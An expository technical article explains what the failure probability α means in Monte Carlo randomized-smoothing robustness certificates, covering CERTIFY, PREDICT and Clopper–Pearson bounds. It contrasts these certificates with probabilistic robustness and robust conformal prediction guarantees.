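# What the failure probability of a Monte Carlo robustness certificate means

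## How a robustness certificate is computed from random samples

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into classes, provably resistant to small malicious changes in its input. The user runs the network on many copies of the input, each with fresh random noise, and takes the most common answer. The share of copies that produce this answer is used to compute the certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter this answer. Because the share comes from a finite random sample, the computed radius can by chance be too large. Users therefore set in advance an upper limit on the probability of this error. This limit, usually 0.001, is called the failure probability and written α.

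Adversarial perturbations are small changes to an input that an attacker chooses to make the classifier give a wrong answer. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) mentions the classic example of a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car recognise it as a yield sign. Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation by its ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that a perturbation of size 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

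Most early defences against such attacks were heuristics, and stronger attacks broke most of them. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every perturbation below a stated size, whatever attack produces it. The first certified defences analysed the network layer by layer and did not scale to large networks. Lecuyer and colleagues instead used differential privacy, a theory of how to add noise to a database query so that no single record has much influence on the answer, and treated the pixels of an image as the records. Their system, PixelDP, produced the first certificates for a large network on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues then proved a larger radius with tools from information theory, and Cohen and colleagues proved the largest one possible for Gaussian noise. Cohen and colleagues' approach has performed best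 of the three, according to *Position* (2025), a critique of how much security certificates provide, and the settings of the algorithms in their 2019 paper became the convention.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Smoothing starts from an ordinary model f, the base classifier, and applies it to noisy copies of an input x. Each copy is x with an independent draw from a normal distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, added to each of its values. f may return "cat" for some copies and "dog" for others, so each class has some probability under this noise. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return, and the probability of that class is the top-class probability, p_A.

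The function g is deterministic. Given f, σ and x, p_A is a fixed number, just as the true share of voters who support a candidate is fixed before anyone runs a poll. Randomness enters only when we estimate p_A.

Suppose now that p_A is at least L, and that L is above one half. Then g returns the same class at every point closer to x than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(L)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal: Φ⁻¹(L) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability L. It is 0 at L = 0.5, about 2.33 at L = 0.99, and it grows without limit as L approaches 1. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues has a more general form, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(L) − Φ⁻¹(U)), where U is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up class. In practice they set U to 1 − L, because a rival can have at most what the top class leaves over, and the formula shrinks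 to the short one.

This can be proved without testing any perturbation. Moving the input by a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the only known fact about f is that it returns the class in question on at least a share L of the old cloud. Cohen and colleagues look for the worst base classifier that fits this fact, the one for which the class loses the most probability in the move. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma of statistical testing, this classifier splits the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at distance σΦ⁻¹(L) from x, and returns the class only on the side that the cloud moves away from. In this worst case, the class has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(L) − ‖δ‖/σ) after the move, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(L). The formula depends on the length of δ but not its direction, so the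 same limit holds in all directions. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) stresses that it also holds for any model architecture and any input. No larger limit can be proved from L alone, because for any longer perturbation there is a base classifier with the same probabilities at x whose smoothed version changes its answer.

### Why anyone has to sample

If p_A were known exactly, the certificate would involve no chance. Lecuyer and colleagues note that the uncertainty in their system's certificates comes only from the sampling.

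p_A is hard to compute exactly because it is the share of a Gaussian distribution around the input that falls inside the region where f returns the top class. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this region sits in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and a deep network offers no usable description of its shape. One can do little more than run the network at a point and read off the class. Exact computation is possible in some simpler cases. For a linear classifier with two classes, p_A follows directly from the distance between the input and the boundary. Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that some variants of smoothing draw the noise from a small finite set, so the user can check every case and get a deterministic certificate. For deep networks under Gaussian noise, the situation has not changed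 since 2019. *RRISE* (2026) still describes p_A as having no closed form, and Monte Carlo estimation (estimation from random samples) with a confidence bound as the standard approach.

### CERTIFY

Cohen and colleagues call their certification procedure CERTIFY. With their default settings, which Voráček describes as standard practice, it runs as follows.

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of x, run f on each, and take the most common class as a guess at the top class.
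2. Draw 100,000 new noisy copies, run f on each, and count the copies on which f returns the guessed class. Each such copy is one vote.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound L on the probability that f returns the guessed class, at level α = 0.001.
4. If L is above one half, return the guessed class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise abstain, that is, return no answer.

The first batch can be as small as 100 copies because f usually assigns most of the noisy copies to one class, which makes that class easy to find. The votes in that batch can't be reused for the bound, because the class with the most votes is likely to lead partly by luck, so its share is on average higher than its true probability. In the second batch, the class is chosen before counting begins, so its number of votes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 100,000 tosses of a coin with a fixed bias.

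If the guess in step 1 is wrong, the user usually just gets no certificate. A class that is not the most probable one has a probability of at most one half. For the bound to exceed one half, such a class would need about 50,490 of the 100,000 votes, which happens with probability at most α. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies the method outside image classification, using the same two independent batches to certify perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints for recognising altered copies of an image.

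The bound in step 3 is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. When k of n copies vote for the class, the procedure considers each candidate value p for the true probability and computes the chance of k or more successes in n independent trials with success probability p. If this chance is α or less, the procedure rejects p as too low to be consistent with the count. The chance rises with p, so the procedure rejects every value up to some point L and keeps every value above it. Software can compute L directly as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, which is how *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) writes it. Whatever the true probability is, L exceeds it in at most a fraction α of repetitions of the sampling, and for many values the fraction is smaller.

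The guarantee, Proposition 2 of Cohen and colleagues, follows from this. With probability at least 1 − α over the noise that CERTIFY draws in steps 1 and 2, if CERTIFY returns a class and a radius R, then g returns that class at x + δ for every δ shorter than R. An abstention never counts as a failure.

### A worked example, and a ceiling

Suppose f returns the guessed class on 99,000 of the 100,000 copies. Using the raw share, 0.99, in the formula would give a radius of 2.33σ, but this radius would be too large about half the time because the raw share overestimates the true probability about that often. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound at α = 0.001 is 0.9890, which gives a certified radius of 2.29σ, or about 1.15 when σ = 0.5. Using the bound instead of the raw share therefore reduces the radius by only about 0.04σ. The reduction is larger with fewer samples. If f returns the guessed class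 on 990 of 1,000 copies, the raw share is still 0.99, but the bound drops to about 0.976 and the radius to about 1.98σ.

The chance of n successes in n trials is pⁿ, so when all the votes agree, the smallest p not ruled out is the one for which pⁿ = α, and the lower bound is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 this bound is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ, the largest any input can get at these settings. CERTIFY would return 3.81σ even if f returned the same class at every point in space, so that the true radius of g was infinite.

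| Samples, all in agreement | Lower bound α^(1/n) at α = 0.001 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Each tenfold increase in the number of samples adds less to the certified radius than the one before. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a radius of 4σ requires roughly 10⁵ samples, but their own formula gives about 218,000.

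On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, where the ceiling on the certified radius is 1.91, Cohen and colleagues certified 29 per cent of their test images as correct at radius 1.5 and none at radius 2.0. Voráček attributes the sharp drop at the end of such curves to the same ceiling, which exists because the lower confidence bound cannot exceed α^(1/n), whatever the count. A user who wants larger radii can take more samples or raise σ, but raising σ reduces ordinary accuracy, which was 57 per cent at σ = 0.5 and 44 per cent at σ = 1.0 in the ImageNet experiments.

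Sampling is the slowest part of certification. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card, and *RRISE* estimates that certifying all 50,000 images in the validation set would take over 1,500 GPU-hours.

### PREDICT

Users often want only the class, without a radius. The PREDICT procedure gives them this with less computation. It draws a single batch of n noisy copies, counts the votes for every class, and compares the leader with the runner-up. If the two classes were equally probable, their votes would split like tosses of a fair coin. PREDICT computes the two-sided p-value for that hypothesis, which is the chance that a fair coin would give a split at least this lopsided in either direction. If the p-value is at most α, it returns the leader, and otherwise it abstains. With 100 copies, votes for only two classes, and α = 0.001, PREDICT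 returns the leader when the split is 67 to 33 but abstains when it is 66 to 34.

PREDICT uses the same votes to pick the leader and to test it. CERTIFY avoids this by drawing a second batch, but the reuse is valid in PREDICT because its two-sided test makes up for picking the leader after the fact. Hung and Fithian (2016) prove this in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*. Their example is an opinion poll of 890 Iowa Republicans in which Donald Trump had 276 votes and Ted Cruz 214. A two-sided test on these 490 votes gives a p-value of 0.006, which needs no correction for the number of other candidates or for not knowing beforehand who would lead. At α = 0.001, PREDICT would have abstained on these numbers. Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, finds that the original argument does not treat ties properly and supplies a version that does.

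Proposition 1 of Cohen and colleagues shows that, for smoothing, the probability that PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) is at most α. This bound applies to one run on one input, not to repeated queries taken together. α can be small even when the number of samples, n, is small, because too few samples lead to abstentions rather than extra errors. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, PREDICT abstained on 12 per cent of images with 100 samples each, 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000. A prediction with 100 samples took 0.15 seconds.

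Both propositions are about agreement with g, and g can misclassify an image. In the run with 100 copies, PREDICT returned the correct label for 65 per cent of the images. For another 23 per cent, it returned a wrong label that appeared to match g's output in a check with 100,000 samples, and these cases do not count as failures in the sense of α.

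## What the proof says about one input

The meaning of α depends on the order of two phrases in the guarantee for CERTIFY: "with probability at least 1 − α" and "for every perturbation". Take any base classifier f, any noise level σ and any input x, and hold them fixed. Then

Pr[ CERTIFY abstains, or g(x + δ) = c for every δ with ‖δ‖ < R ] ≥ 1 − α

where c and R are the class and the radius that CERTIFY returns. The probability is over the noise in CERTIFY's two batches and over nothing else.

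The words "for every δ" stand inside the brackets, so there is one set of unlucky draws for all perturbations, with total probability at most α. On any other draw, no perturbation inside the radius changes the answer of g. If the words stood outside the brackets, the statement would be weaker. It would guarantee only that, for each perturbation taken separately, the answer of g stays the same with probability at least 1 − α. Each perturbation could then have its own small set of unlucky draws. Because there are infinitely many perturbations, these sets could together contain every possible draw, and an attacker might find a perturbation that changes the answer each time.

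The words "for every x" stand outside the brackets, so the statement is a per-input guarantee. For each input fixed in advance, the draw is good with high probability. Moving "for every x" inside the brackets would give an all-inputs guarantee, under which a single draw is, with high probability, good for every input at once. The proof does not establish this. Different inputs can have different unlucky draws, so x must be chosen before the noise is drawn.

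### Where chance enters the proof

Cohen and colleagues prove the guarantee in three steps.

1. Whatever class c the first batch suggests, the Clopper–Pearson bound L from the second batch is no larger than the true probability of c, except on a set of draws with total probability at most α.
2. CERTIFY returns a radius only if L is above one half.
3. If L is above one half and no larger than the true probability of c, the theorem about g applies, and g returns c at every point closer to x than σΦ⁻¹(L).

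Only step 1 involves chance, and it concerns one number at one point, with no perturbation. Step 3 is a deterministic theorem that covers every perturbation below the radius, so the attacker's method makes no difference. The attacker may know f, σ and x, have unlimited computing power, and even see the noise that CERTIFY used. If the draw was good, none of this helps, because g does not depend on the draw. If the draw was unlucky, the radius may be too large, and α does not limit how easily the attacker can exploit the error. *Double Down on Defense* makes the source of chance explicit by giving its 1 − α as a probability "over the certification samples".

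An attacker can also act earlier, by supplying x. A system in use certifies whatever input it receives, which may already be a perturbed version of a clean image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* explains that if g gives the same answer everywhere within R of the received image, and the clean image lies within R of it, then g gives the clean image that answer too. The per-input guarantee holds for a malicious input as for any other, provided that the attacker chooses it before the system draws the noise. The paper's threat model includes this condition by assuming that the noise is fresh for every query and that the attacker does not know it when choosing the perturbation.

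The conclusion concerns g, which nobody can compute exactly. A user who receives x + δ has to run PREDICT on it, with new noise and a new chance of error, and PREDICT may abstain. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make abstention likely without leaving the certified radius, by choosing a perturbation that lowers the top class's probability to just over one half and raises a rival's to just under it. If the top class has probability 0.51 and the rival 0.49, PREDICT with 100 copies abstains about 999 times in 1,000. The certificate is still correct, since g's output has not changed, but the user gets no prediction. Cohen and colleagues suggest a variant of the theorem that would certify a smaller radius, within which the top class keeps a clear margin.

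### Why the guess and the count need separate samples

Step 1 of the proof requires the class to be fixed before counting begins. CERTIFY chooses the class from the first batch of samples and counts only in the second, so the condition holds whichever class it chooses, and none of α has to be set aside for a wrong guess.

If one batch were instead used both to choose the class and to estimate its probability, the estimate would tend to be too high. For example, when f returns "cat" and "dog" almost equally often on an input, the class that leads in a batch of 100 has 54 votes on average. Hung and Fithian call this effect by its usual name, the winner's curse.

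With separate batches and the default settings, the guessed class has just under a 0.001 chance of reaching, by luck, the roughly 50,490 votes that a certificate requires. With one batch, the bound is too high whenever either "cat" or "dog" reaches that count, which happens with probability nearly 0.002. More classes cannot make this worse, because no three classes can each have close to half of the probability. Reusing the votes therefore at most doubles the failure probability, and a single-batch procedure could compensate by computing the bound at α/2.

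The two-sided test in PREDICT contains the same factor of two. Hung and Fithian note that a one-tailed test would be enough on an independent sample. CERTIFY avoids the factor by drawing 100 extra copies, a small addition to the 100,000 it draws anyway.

### From an overestimate to a successful attack

Three things can go wrong with a certificate, and α directly limits only the first of them:

- an overestimate: the bound L is above the true probability of the guessed class;
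- a false certificate: CERTIFY returns a class and a radius R, but at some point closer to x than R, g returns a different class;
- a successful attack: an attacker finds such a point.

A successful attack requires a false certificate, which by step 3 of the proof requires an overestimate. Each of the three therefore has probability at most α, but a false certificate can be much rarer than an overestimate, and a successful attack can be much rarer still.

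Some overestimates are harmless because CERTIFY still abstains, as it does when the guessed class has a true probability of 0.3 and L comes out at 0.31, which is below one half. Others are harmless because g is more robust than the formula guarantees. The formula assumes the worst base classifier consistent with the vote, and the real f may be far from the worst.

How much protection this gives depends on f. A linear classifier with two classes gets none. Cohen and colleagues show that g is then identical to f and that the formula, given the true p_A, returns the exact distance to the decision boundary. If CERTIFY has selected the right class, any overestimate of p_A therefore puts the radius past the boundary and produces a false certificate.

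The provable radius can also be much smaller than the true radius. Let the inputs be points on a line, with σ = 1, and let f return "dog" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "cat" everywhere else. At x = 0, f returns "cat" for a noisy copy with probability 0.54, so the formula gives a radius of only 0.1. But noisy copies are most likely to land in the "dog" interval when x = 0, and even then the probability is only 0.46. So g returns "cat" on the whole line, and any radius that CERTIFY could attach to "cat" would be correct. Widening the interval until this probability is just under one half makes the provable radius as small as one likes, while the true radius stays infinite.

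Deep networks lie between these two cases. Part of their slack comes from the shortcut of setting the runner-up's probability to 1 − L. Suppose that the top class has probability 0.7 and three other classes have 0.1 each. The short formula gives a radius of 0.52σ, but the general formula, which uses the runner-up's actual 0.1, gives 0.90σ. The certificate would exceed 0.90σ only if L came out above 0.81, which is about 80 standard errors above the true value with 100,000 samples. Cohen and colleagues observed that the remaining probability tends to go to a single runner-up, in which case the shortcut reduces the radius only slightly. For one model with σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Voráček measured an average certified radius of 0.50 with the shortcut and 0.61 with a separate bound for the runner-up. The separate bound can fail too, so α has to be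 split between the two bounds.

A false certificate need not lead to a successful attack. The claimed radius is usually only slightly too large. For example, if p_A = 0.99 and the base classifier is the worst case, the true radius is 2.33σ. Under the default settings, the claimed radius is too large in about 1 in 1,000 runs, and then typically by about 0.003σ. The probability that it is too large by 0.1σ is below 10⁻²⁰. An attacker has to find a point in the thin shell between the true and claimed radii, in a space with thousands of dimensions. The attacker can't compute g either and has to estimate its outputs by sampling.

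Cohen and colleagues tried to fool a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 using perturbations larger than the certified radius, where the theorem gives no guarantee. Their attack, a form of projected gradient descent, takes 20 steps. Each step uses 1,000 noisy copies of the input to estimate which direction most increases the classifier's error, moves a short way in that direction, and shortens the perturbation if it exceeds the size limit. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, report that the attack succeeded 17 per cent of the time when the perturbation could be up to 1.5 times the certified radius, and 53 per cent of the time when it could be up to twice the radius.

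The attack failed on most images even at 1.5 times the certified radius. This could mean that g was robust there or that the attack was too weak. Cohen and colleagues concede that the attack optimises a substitute for the attacker's real goal, and they leave effective attacks on smoothing to other work. The success rates are therefore lower bounds on how often adversarial examples exist at those distances.

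### A misreading of α

Dahiya and colleagues also write in their threat model that when α is 0.001, "the probability that an adversarial example can be found within the certified radius" is by definition less than 0.1 per cent.

This sentence is correct on one reading. If "can be found" means "exists", and the probability refers to the time before the noise is drawn, then for a fixed input there is at most a 0.1 per cent chance that CERTIFY will return a radius with an adversarial example inside it. Cohen and colleagues, who set α = 0.001, likewise describe the 0.1 per cent as a bound on the chance that CERTIFY returns a radius in which g is not truly robust.

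The wording of Dahiya and colleagues makes the failure probability the chance that a search finds an adversarial example inside a radius CERTIFY has already returned. Read this way, their sentence is wrong. Once the radius is returned, an adversarial example either exists inside it or doesn't. If none exists, every attack fails, however long it runs. If one exists, the chance of finding it depends on the attacker's skill and patience, and could be close to 0 or close to 1.

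The difference matters most to someone who expects many attacks. If the certified radius for an image is correct, no attack on g within that radius can succeed, however many are tried. The probability that CERTIFY returns an incorrect radius does not grow with the number of attempts. If each attempt instead had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, 1,000 attempts on one image would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and the certificate would be of little use against a persistent attacker.

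The misreading also leads to a false comparison between the 0.1 per cent, at the certified radius, and the rates of 17 and 53 per cent that Dahiya and colleagues quote in the same passage for 1.5 times and twice that radius. Those two rates are the shares of test images on which one particular attack succeeded, and a better attack would raise them. The 0.1 per cent limits the probability of a sampling error, so no attack can raise it. The mistake does not affect the paper's main result, which concerns attackers who tamper with the random number generator.

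### One certificate in hand

At α = 0.001, the 99.9 per cent guarantee describes how CERTIFY behaves over repeated draws, and it counts every abstention as a success. It does not mean that a particular certificate is correct with probability 99.9 per cent. Voráček notes that confidence intervals give no guarantee after the fact for any individual estimate. A certificate exists only if CERTIFY did not abstain, and the share of errors among those runs can be far higher than α.

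Suppose a company tries to certify 10,000 inputs at some chosen radius. On 10 of them, g is robust at that radius, and CERTIFY certifies all 10. On the other 9,990, g is not robust, and CERTIFY issues a certificate for each with probability at most 0.001, so there can be up to about 10 false certificates on average. At that upper limit, the company would hold about 20 certificates on average, half of them wrong, even though the probability of a false certificate was at most 0.001 for every input. The same problem occurs in screening for a rare disease, where a test that rarely errs can still produce mostly false alarms.

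The worst case depends on how common robust inputs are. The table assumes that CERTIFY certifies every robust input and certifies each non-robust input with the maximum probability, 0.001.

| Share of inputs that are robust at the radius | Expected share of false certificates among those issued |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |

These are worst cases, and they require more than a shortage of robust inputs. The non-robust inputs must also lie just below the threshold for certification. Suppose the chosen radius equals σ, so that an input needs a top-class probability above 0.8413. If all 9,990 non-robust inputs had a top-class probability of almost exactly 0.8413, the company could expect about 10 false certificates. At 0.84, each input would have about a 1 in 90,000 chance of being falsely certified, and the expected total would drop to about 0.1. At 0.83,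 the chance is practically zero. The worst cases also require f to resemble a linear classifier closely enough that g changes its answer at the smallest perturbation the formula allows.

Ordinary test images would come near the worst case only if they were concentrated in a band about a thousandth wide. Someone who deliberately picks inputs at the edge of certification could get much closer. The band is wider with fewer samples, so a company that used 1,000 samples for each input would have more borderline cases than one that used 100,000.

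Turning α into a probability for a single certificate requires knowing how top-class probabilities are distributed over the inputs the system receives, and the proof assumes nothing about that distribution. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* offers a guarantee averaged over future inputs, but the number in that guarantee is not the α in CERTIFY.

### How far the true error falls below α

Even overestimates occur with probability less than α for most values of p_A. Statisticians often call the Clopper–Pearson interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of an approximation, not because it fails with probability exactly α. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) requires an interval with "exact coverage" but defines this as containing the true value with probability at least 1 − α. Voráček calls the Clopper–Pearson interval conservative,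 which is more accurate.

The error is below α for most values of p_A because votes are whole numbers. A batch of n copies has only n + 1 possible counts, and therefore at most n + 1 possible bounds, so the error can equal α for at most n + 1 values of p_A. It is lower for all others. Voráček plots the coverage for n = 100 and α = 0.001. The coverage is 1 when the true probability is above about 0.93, which means the bound never fails there. This is because the bound is only 0.933 even if all 100 votes agree, so it can't overestimate a higher probability. The binomial distribution gives the error at any value of p_A.

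| True probability p_A | Vote counts (of 100) that give an overestimate | Chance of an overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 66 or more | 0.0009 |
| 0.90 | 99 or 100 | 0.0003 |
| 0.92 | 100 | 0.0002 |
| 0.93 | 100 | 0.0007 |
| 0.95 | none | 0 |

With 100,000 samples, the steps between possible counts are small relative to the spread of the votes, so the error is close to α over most of the range. It falls well below α only when p_A is near 1. It is about half of α at p_A = 0.9999 and zero above 0.99993. An input on which f almost never changes its answer therefore cannot receive a false certificate under the default settings. The tradeoff is that the radius cannot exceed 3.81σ.

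Voráček removes the slack by drawing a random number W, uniform between 0 and 1, after the votes are in. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson procedure rejects a candidate value p if the chance of k or more votes is at most α. His randomized version multiplies the chance of exactly k votes by W before adding the chance of more than k, so it rejects more values of p and returns a higher bound. When p_A is 0.92 and n is 100, the ordinary bound is too high only when all 100 votes agree, which has a probability of 0.00024. The randomized bound is also too high in about 36 per cent of the cases where 99 votes agree, which brings the total probability to the allowed 0.001.

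He proves that the error equals α for every true probability, and that no other valid bound at the same level is tighter. His lower bound excludes any given value below the true probability at least as often as any other such bound does. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which also underlies the formula for the radius.

The gain is greatest when all n votes agree, where the randomized bound is (α/W)^(1/n) instead of α^(1/n). With 100,000 samples, W = 0.5 raises the radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ, and W = 0.01 raises it to about 4.07σ. When W is below α, the procedure rejects every value of p below 1, so the bound is 1 and the formula gives an infinite radius. Exact coverage requires this, because a bound that fails with probability α even when p_A is extremely close to 1 must sometimes be higher still. Voráček describes the resulting certificates as strictly stronger, and they are at least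 as large on every draw. They are larger because the procedure uses the part of α that the ordinary bound leaves unused, and an input that had no chance of an overestimate under the ordinary bound now has a chance of 0.001.

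## Guarantees whose probability is over something else

Many other guarantees for neural networks come with a figure such as 99.9 per cent, and some use the same Clopper–Pearson bound as CERTIFY, but their probabilities are over the perturbation, the prompt, the data or the model's weights. A guarantee over random perturbations, for example, does not cover an attacker who chooses the perturbation.

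### Random perturbations

Probabilistic robustness is the share of perturbations that leave a classifier's answer unchanged. For a base classifier f and a fixed input x, a typical guarantee is

Pr over δ [ f(x + δ) = f(x) ] ≥ 0.999

where only the perturbation δ is random. *RoMA* (2021) draws the perturbed input uniformly from a ball around x, and counts a changed answer as harmless if the classifier's confidence in it is below a set limit. Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate the probability that a network violates a stated property on inputs from a chosen distribution. Plain sampling would almost never hit a very rare violation, so they use multi-level splitting, which approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones and multiplies their estimated probabilities. If the method finds a violation, this proves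 that one exists. If it finds none, the result is only a statistical estimate.

Some definitions make the input random too. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) averages a loss over both inputs and perturbations. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) bounds the probability that a network treats two nearby inputs differently when both come from the real-world distribution. Both are meant for natural variation, not attacks. More recently, *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a measure that suggests, with high probability, an upper bound on a network's mean squared error on a data set under input noise.

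An attacker can pick δ from the remaining 0.1 per cent without violating the guarantee. If f is deterministic, that δ works every time.

Smoothing starts from the top-class probability p_A, which is the probabilistic robustness of f under Gaussian noise. Even a p_A of 0.99 does not guarantee that f withstands a chosen perturbation, since f's prediction may change right next to x. The certified radius applies only to the smoothed classifier g.

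### Random prompts

An evaluator can test a language model in a similar way, by drawing prompts from a fixed distribution D, checking each answer, and computing a Clopper–Pearson bound from the count of acceptable ones. D might consist of a list of harmful requests combined with randomly chosen wordings. The result has the form

Pr over prompts from D [ the answer is acceptable ] ≥ 0.999, with confidence 99.9 per cent

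The 0.999 is a share of the prompts in D, while the confidence is over the evaluator's random sample of prompts. To support this statement, the evaluator needs 6,905 prompts with no failures. If the model also generates its answers randomly, the 0.999 is a probability over both prompts and answers.

Attackers can write a prompt that D would never produce, or search for one of the failures that D does contain. Even an unskilled user who draws prompts from D could meet a failure about once in 1,000 prompts, because the 0.1 per cent, unlike CERTIFY's α, is a rate of failure in use.

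### Random data

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single one, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the true label. It needs a trained model, a score that is high when a label fits an input badly (for example, one minus the model's probability for that label), and a calibration set of labelled examples the model was not trained on.

Suppose there are 99 calibration examples and the user wants 90 per cent coverage. The procedure computes the score of the true label for each example and takes the 90th lowest as the threshold. For a new input, it returns every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new example comes from the same source as the others, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the top 10 places, so the set misses the true label at most 10 per cent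 of the time. In general,

Pr over calibration and test data [ y ∈ C(x) ] ≥ 1 − γ

where y is the true label, C(x) is the returned set and γ is the permitted miss rate. (The literature calls this rate α as well, although it has nothing to do with CERTIFY's α.) The argument requires only that the examples be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. It makes no assumption about the model, and a poor model simply produces large sets.

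The guarantee is an average over examples, so failures can be concentrated in one group. If one class makes up 10 per cent of the data, the prediction sets could omit the correct label for every example in that class and still have 90 per cent coverage. The guarantee also averages over calibration sets. For a fixed calibration set, coverage follows a beta distribution under mild assumptions (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025, *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*). With 99 calibration examples, the standard deviation is about three percentage points, so a user with an unlucky calibration set could be left with 85 per cent coverage.

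An attacker who perturbs the test input breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer applies. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reports that very small adversarial perturbations brought the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction on CIFAR-10 close to zero.

### Conformal prediction under attack

Robust conformal prediction keeps the data random but lets an attacker choose the perturbation:

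Pr over calibration and test data [ y ∈ C(x̃) for every x̃ within r of x ] ≥ 1 − γ

Gendler and colleagues introduced the problem in 2021 together with a method called RSCP. RSCP smooths each label's score by averaging it over Gaussian noise added to the input, then applies Φ⁻¹ to the average. The result can change by at most r/σ when an attacker moves the input by r, so RSCP adds r/σ to the threshold. If the true label passes the old threshold on the clean input, it must pass the new one on the perturbed input.

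This argument requires the exact average, which nobody can compute for a deep network. RSCP used an estimate from a finite number of noisy copies and did not account for its error, so the true label can drop out of the set because of sampling error. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) point out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that this omission makes the guarantee invalid in practice, even though the method worked well in experiments.

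One could attach a confidence bound to every estimated score, but the threshold depends on all of the calibration examples. Yan and colleagues consider 10,000 calibration examples with 99.9 per cent confidence in each bound. The probability that all the bounds hold is then 0.999^10,000, or about 0.000045. This figure exaggerates the problem, because the threshold is set by a place in a ranking. About 10 failed bounds can shift it by only about 10 places, and a method could allow for that.

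Yan and colleagues instead avoid bounding the calibration scores at all. In their corrected method, RSCP+, the estimate itself serves as the score. It is random, but each example gets its own independent noise, so the scores remain exchangeable and the ranking argument still works for clean inputs. Sampling error now matters only for the test example, where the proof has to connect the estimate on the clean input with the estimate on the perturbed one. It does so in three steps:

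1. The exact average on the clean input is at most the estimate plus b, except with probability β.
2. Moving the input by r changes the exact average by no more than the smoothing bound allows.
3. The estimate on the perturbed input is at most the exact average there plus b, except with probability β.

The margin b comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. With N noisy copies, b = √(ln(1/β) / 2N). The two sampling steps fail with total probability at most 2β, so RSCP+ sets its threshold for coverage 1 − γ + 2β on clean inputs, which leaves 1 − γ after subtracting 2β for sampling error. This final 1 − γ is a probability over both the data and the noise.

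Splitting the error budget has little effect. With β = 0.001, the threshold has to achieve 90.2 per cent rather than the target of 90 per cent. The margin b has a much larger effect. With N = 256 it is 0.116, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it enters the calculation twice. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and r/σ is 0.5, the ratio in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Allowing for the attack alone raises the threshold to 0.85. Also allowing for sampling error raises it to 1.04, which is above the highest possible score, so the set includes every label.

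This also happened in the experiments. With the original scores, RSCP+ returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 (a similar data set with 100 classes), and all 1,000 on ImageNet. Such sets always contain the true label but give the user no information. Yan and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that fewer lie near the threshold and a shift adds fewer extra labels. This reduced the average set to 2.3 labels on CIFAR-10 and 26 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the same kind of score still gave all 1,000 labels with Hoeffding's inequality, but an average of 59 with a bound that uses the observed variance. Increasing the number of noisy copies from 256 to 4,096 also reduced the CIFAR-10 average from 2.29 to 1.82.

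### Smaller corrections, and none

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) avoids sampling error by using neural network verifiers, which compute bounds on a network's output from its weights. This requires access to the weights, and Zargarbashi and Bojchevski note that the paper's experiments use a radius of only 0.02. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) uses smoothed scores, with more information about their distribution. With 2,000 noisy copies per input and a target of 90 per cent, it still returned every label on ImageNet once Zargarbashi and Bojchevski included the sampling correction.

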